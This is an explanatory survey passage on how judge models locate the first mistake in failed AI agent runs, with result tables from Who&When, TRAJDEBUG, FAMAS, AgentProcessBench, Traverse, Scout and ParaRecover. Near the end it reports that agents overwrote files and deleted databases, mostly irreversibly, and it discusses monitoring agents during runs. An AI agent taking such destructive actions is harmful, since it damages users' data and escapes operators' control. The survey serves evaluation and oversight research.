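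Training rewarded the model for a diagnosis close to the reference and for a corrected call with exactly the right tool and arguments, so a fluent explanation followed by another bad call received less reward. The next table gives accuracy, averaged over three runs, on the multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public test of tool use.

| Model | Before training | After training |
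|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.12% | 7.12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.00% | 14.88% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.25% | 20.75% |

All three models improved, although the best still failed about four out of five tasks. The table doesn't separate the effect of reflection from that of extra practice with tool calls, but it shows that training on errors with known corrections can help, even for models about as large as those that did badly in Zhou's test.

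Every failure in the training examples came with an error message. The refund run produced no error message, so an agent trained this way would have had nothing to reflect on.

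## Asking a second model to find the first mistake

When a run fails without an error message, a developer can ask a second language model to find the first mistake in the trace, which is the earliest step whose error leads to the failure. In the refund run, the first mistake is in step 2, where the model misread the date, although the damage happened in step 3.

### Three ways to question a judge

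*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, an early test of this idea. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together, for example one that browses the web and one that reads files. The judge has to name both the agent responsible and the step where the mistake happened. Three experts found the right answers by reading the logs, which took 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers and settled those by discussion.

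The researchers tried three ways of questioning GPT-4o. These are its average scores over two kinds of system, with and without access to the correct answer to the task:

| Method | What the judge does | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | Reads the whole log and names the agent and step | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | Reads one step at a time and stops at the first that looks wrong | 32.1% | 14.2% |
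| Binary search | Decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole log helps the judge see which agent misled the others, but the judge has trouble picking one step out of a long text. The step-by-step judge concentrates on each step but has to decide before it sees the consequences. Even its 14.2% accuracy is barely better than guessing. On the one hand-built system, whose runs had up to 130 steps, no method found the right step in more than 9% of runs.

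On the hand-built system, though, the all-at-once method came within five steps of the mistake in 43% of runs. All three methods also identified the agent that caused the most failures overall, so a developer could combine many unreliable verdicts to decide which agent to improve.

### Better models and a better method

Qi and colleagues built TRAJDEBUG to separate the critical error from the others. It has three stages.

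1. A model reads each step with a shortened version of the history and lists possible errors. For each one, it must quote both the wrong statement or action and the text that it contradicts.
2. The model groups errors about the same thing and checks what became of them. It drops those that the agent repaired cheaply and those that had no effect.
3. The model chooses the critical error from the remaining candidates.

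The first stage prevents the judge from inventing errors, but it could miss the misread date because nothing in the refund log contradicts that date.

The next table compares results on Who&When. In every row the judge had to find the exact step without knowing the answer to the task.

| Method and judge | Hand-built system, 58 runs | Generated systems, 126 runs |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, GPT-4o (2025) | 3.5% | 13.5% |
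| Direct prompt, Qwen3-235B | 17.2% | 42.1% |
| Direct prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.6% | 46.8% |
| TRAJDEBUG, Qwen3-235B | 22.4% | 48.4% |

Only the two Qwen rows compare the methods using the same model. There, TRAJDEBUG found the right step in three more hand-built runs and eight more generated ones than the direct prompt did. Across seven sets of failed runs, its average accuracy was 34.1%, compared with 25.7% for the direct prompt.

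The difference between GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B is much larger, which suggests that newer models account for most of the progress. But the prompts also differed, and newer models may have been trained on the public Who&When data. Mistakes in long runs are still hard to find. On 86 coding runs that averaged 120 steps, TRAJDEBUG found the critical step in 24% and the direct prompt found it in 17%.

### Running the task again

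A developer can also rerun a failed task and look for actions that recur in the failed runs. Programmers use a similar method, spectrum-based fault localisation, to find faulty code. Ge, Xie and colleagues adapted it to agents in a system called FAMAS, described in *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025).

FAMAS runs the task 20 more times. A language model then turns each log into a list of entries, each giving an agent, its action and the result, and groups entries with the same meaning. The basic score for an entry is

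K = ½ × (F / F_all + F / (F + S))

Here F is the number of failed runs that contain the entry, F_all is the total number of failed runs, and S is the number of successful runs that contain it. Suppose 14 of the 21 runs fail. A badly worded search appears in 12 of the failures and one of the successes, so its score is ½ × (12/14 + 12/13) = 0.89. Making a plan appears in all 21 runs and scores ½ × (14/14 + 14/21) = 0.83. The search ranks higher even though the plan appears in more failures.

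FAMAS multiplies this score by factors for how typical the action is of its agent and how often it occurs in the original failed run. On Who&When, it identified the right agent in 57.6% of failures and the right action in 29.4%. The best prompting methods with GPT-4o reached 54.6% and 19.7% when given the answer to the task. That is the fairest comparison, because FAMAS depends on knowing which of its reruns succeeded.

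FAMAS was better than the best prompt at finding the action only on the hand-built system, where it scored 41.4% and the prompt scored 8.8%. On the generated systems, the step-by-step prompt did slightly better than FAMAS (25.5% against 23.8%). FAMAS also has an easier target, since one entry can cover several steps. In one example, the agent made the same kind of faulty search at steps 3 and 21.

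The factor for repetition may explain much of the gain. With the default settings, it is 1 for an action that occurs once in the failed run and 7.6 for one that occurs twice, which can outweigh the rest of the formula. Without the extra factors, accuracy on the hand-built system was 24.1%. FAMAS may therefore partly be finding actions that a stuck agent repeats, and repetition is a poor sign of failure on some tasks.

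The method took an average of 105 minutes per failure, and a shop can't issue a real refund 20 more times. It also needs the runs to differ. An agent that always reads dates with the month first would fail every time, and the order lookup, the misreading and the payment would all get the same basic score.

### Three labels for a step

Who&When marks one mistake in each failed run. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, labelled every step in 1,000 runs by five models, including 472 successful runs. The tasks included web research, function calls and customer service. Two experts independently gave each of the 8,509 steps one of three labels:

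| Label | Meaning | Invented example from the refund task |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Correct, and moves the task forward | The agent looks up the order |
| 0 | Reasonable, but adds little | The agent tries the courier's tracking page, which is offline |
| −1 | Wrong or harmful | The agent misreads the delivery date |

The experts agreed on 89.1% of the steps. They could see labels from three language models while they worked, which might have influenced them. A separate group that labelled 100 runs without seeing the models' labels agreed with the final labels on 84% of steps, so the influence was probably limited.

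After a mistake, every later step that depends on it also gets the label −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or starts an unrelated subtask. In the refund run, the payment would get −1 even though the order number and amount were right, because the decision to pay relied on the wrong date.

Fan and colleagues tested this rule by having judges choose the best of eight attempts at each GAIA question. When the judge used the rule, the success rate rose from 50.9% to 64.2% for the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 52.8% to 58.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. It fell from 52.8% to 49.1% for the ordinary version of DeepSeek-V3.2. The percentages fit a set of only 53 questions, so the changes are seven, three and two questions.

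Neutral steps were the hardest to judge. An agent that doesn't know where to find something has to try several places, and an empty search may look like a mistake even if it rules one out. The value of such a search often depends on what the agent does next. The judges made errors in both directions, but they often labelled neutral steps as correct, in line with a general bias towards approval.

About 63% of steps were correct, judging from the shares in the paper, so a judge that approved every step would score about 63%. Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning did best, at 81.6%, while most open-weight judges scored below 63%. Gemini also found the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 65.8% of runs. This figure isn't comparable with the results on Who&When, where every run contains an error, so a judge can't score points by recognising a clean run.

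### Traverse

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on longer runs. Its benchmark, Traverse, contains 1,423 finished runs with 44,341 steps. In 600 runs an agent fixes software, in 721 it works in a computer terminal, and in 102 it analyses biological data. The judge must find the first mistake or answer that there is none, which is the correct answer for 538 of the runs.

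A step counts as a mistake if it meets three conditions. The agent must have committed to a decision, rather than just read a file. The decision must have been wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and it must have led away from any path to solving the task. Two annotators independently looked for the first such step in each run. A third settled disagreements, and the team discarded the few runs that remained unresolved. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for its location.

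The table shows how six models did on the software and terminal runs. "Located" and "noticed" are shares of the runs with a mistake. "False alarms", calculated from the published precision and recall, is the share of clean runs in which the judge reported a mistake.

| Judge | Software: located | Software: noticed | Software: false alarms | Terminal: located | Terminal: noticed | Terminal: false alarms |
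|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 71% | 48% | 30% | 97% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12% | 62% | 34% | 32% | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 32% | 17% | 25% | 92% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 82% | 55% | 32% | 98% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 66% | 39% | 28% | 92% | 72% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19% | 74% | 54% | 23% | 84% | 62% |

Every judge located the first mistake in fewer than a third of the software runs that had one. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of it in 49% of these runs, so a developer who also checked the three steps on either side would find it more often. On the science runs, the best judge located 63% of first mistakes, but those runs averaged only nine steps and only 38 contained a mistake.

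The instructions may explain part of the difficulty on the software runs. The annotators counted a mistake even if the agent later recovered, but the judges' prompt defined an error as something that contributes to a wrong outcome or prevents a solution. A judge that followed this definition could report no error in a run where the agent recovered, and its answer would count as a miss. In the larger collection of 2,518 runs behind the benchmark, coding agents solved the task in 72% of the runs with a mistake.

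In the larger collection, 588 runs failed without any single decisive mistake. Conversely, then, if some of these are among Traverse's clean runs, a judge's correct detection of a failure would count as a false alarm. The preprint also has an unexplained inconsistency, since its 600 software runs supposedly come from a collection that contains only 565.

### What false alarms cost

Rahman and colleagues conclude that noticing a mistake is much easier than locating it, and cite F1 scores of up to 0.88 on the terminal runs. However, 75% of those runs contain a mistake, so flagging every run would score 0.86. On the software runs, flagging everything would score 0.68, and only GPT-5.5 did better, with 0.70. The judges clearly beat this baseline only on the science runs, where they scored between 0.66 and 0.80, compared with 0.54 for flagging everything.

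Mistakes are probably rarer in a working system than in a benchmark, so a larger share of the flagged runs would be false alarms. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 coding runs contain a mistake. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.5 would flag 82 of them, along with about 490 of the 900 clean runs. A reviewer would have to read more than 570 runs to find the 82. Claude Opus 4.6 would flag only about 150 clean runs, but it would also flag only 32 of the runs with mistakes.

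### After a failure or during a run

A developer who knows that a run failed only needs to locate the mistake, and a wrong answer from the second model wastes some reading time. An operator watching a run in progress doesn't know whether anything is wrong and has to find out before the agent does something irreversible. Existing tests mostly cover locating the mistake in a run that is known to have failed.

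| Test | What the judge reads | Does it include runs without an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When and the TRAJDEBUG tests | Finished runs that failed | No |
| FAMAS | A finished run that failed, plus 20 reruns with known outcomes | Only among the reruns |
| AgentProcessBench | Finished runs | Yes |
| Traverse | Finished runs | Yes |
| ParaRecover (described below) | Unfinished runs | No |

None of these experiments measures whether a judge can notice a mistake during a run when it doesn't know whether there is one. The step-by-step method on Who&When comes closest, because the judge sees only the steps so far, but that test included only failed runs. A judge that reads a finished run can also use later evidence, such as a failing test, that an operator wouldn't have during the run.

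Researchers could adapt Traverse by showing the judge only the beginning of each run. Traverse's labels suit this because the annotators judged each decision by what the agent knew at the time. The judge would have to decide again after every step, so its false alarms would add up over a run, and acting on one could cause a run to fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

A monitor would also have to look for unsafe actions, not only first mistakes. In a separate check, a language model found 65 unsafe actions in the larger collection, including overwriting files and deleting databases. Three quarters were irreversible, and 54% occurred at steps that the annotators had labelled correct.

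### Choosing between finished attempts

To test whether a judge can make agents more reliable, Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a judge with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 labelled runs. Scout first imitated written assessments that matched the labels, then learned by reinforcement from its own verdicts. For runs with a mistake, the main part of the reward was

R = R_c × R_i

where R_c is the share of correct steps that Scout approves and R_i is the share of wrong steps that it catches. A judge that approves everything has an R_c of 1 and an R_i of 0. The average of the two would give it 0.5, but their product gives it nothing. This matters because about 91% of the steps in the training data are correct.

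Rahman and colleagues state that Scout locates mistakes better than much larger models, but give no accuracy for it in the paper's text or tables. They do report a test in which a judge chose one of several finished attempts at each task:

| Method | Terminal-Bench 2.0, 89 tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| One attempt, GPT-5.4 | 81.8% | 76.2% |
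| One attempt, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.4% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash chooses | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Scout chooses | 90.2% | 78.0% |

Scout gained about seven tasks out of 89 on Terminal-Bench and six out of 500 on SWE-bench, compared with the best single agent. On the science tasks, which it was not trained on, the success rate rose from 50.1% to 53.2% with 16 attempts per task. The larger gain on Terminal-Bench may partly reflect familiarity, because most of Scout's training runs came from an earlier collection of Terminal-Bench runs.

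Scout chose between attempts by estimating the chance that each whole run was correct. It didn't use the location of a mistake. The test therefore shows that a small trained judge can pick better attempts, but it doesn't show that finding the first mistake makes an agent more reliable. The method also works only when the agent can make several attempts and discard the bad ones.

### From diagnosis to repair

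Noticing a mistake doesn't guarantee that an agent will recover from it. In the collection behind Traverse, coding agents recovered in 76% of runs whether or not they noticed their first mistake. In the terminal, agents recovered in 18% of runs when they noticed it and 16% when they didn't.

*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tests diagnosis and repair separately. Each of its 10,626 cases gives a model a partly completed plan that contains at least one error. Some subtasks depend on others, while the rest can run in parallel. The model has to explain what went wrong and revise the plan. Some of the errors arose naturally, and the researchers planted others, such as a wrong argument or a missing dependency. Another model simulated the tools.

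GPT-5.2 had the best diagnosis score in the simpler cases, 81.8 out of 100, but scored only 41.2 for repair. DeepSeek-V4-pro scored 72.4 for diagnosis and 58.2 for repair, the best repair score of any model. The type of error affected repair more for some models than for others. DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 84.3 for diagnosing wrong arguments and 69.3 for diagnosing redundant calls, but its repair scores for the two were close, at 54.4 and 55.5. GPT-4o mini's repair scores varied much more, from 16.8 for wrong tool names to 32.8 for wrong arguments.

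A low repair score doesn't necessarily mean that the task failed. Guan and colleagues also penalise unnecessary changes and slow solutions. One of the five repair criteria is

E = S × min(1, G / T)

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, G is the smallest number of rounds needed and T is the number the model took. A plan that succeeds in six rounds when three would have been enough scores 0.5. GPT-5.2 still completed 92.6% of the tasks, so its repairs were often wasteful rather than wrong.

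Qi and colleagues tested whether a judge's diagnosis helps another agent. GLM-5.1 first attempted 264 customer-service and coding tasks and solved 207. It then retried each failed task with advice based on the judge's diagnosis. The total rose to 235 when the judge used TRAJDEBUG and to 231 when the same judge was given a simple prompt. They did not test retries without advice, so it is unclear how many tasks a second attempt alone would have solved.

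That test also required knowing which attempts had failed. In a more realistic version, the researchers collected advice from failures on a third of the tasks and gave all of it to GLM-5.1 before it attempted the other 176. It solved 148 of these with advice from TRAJDEBUG, 140 with advice from the simple prompt and 138 with no advice.
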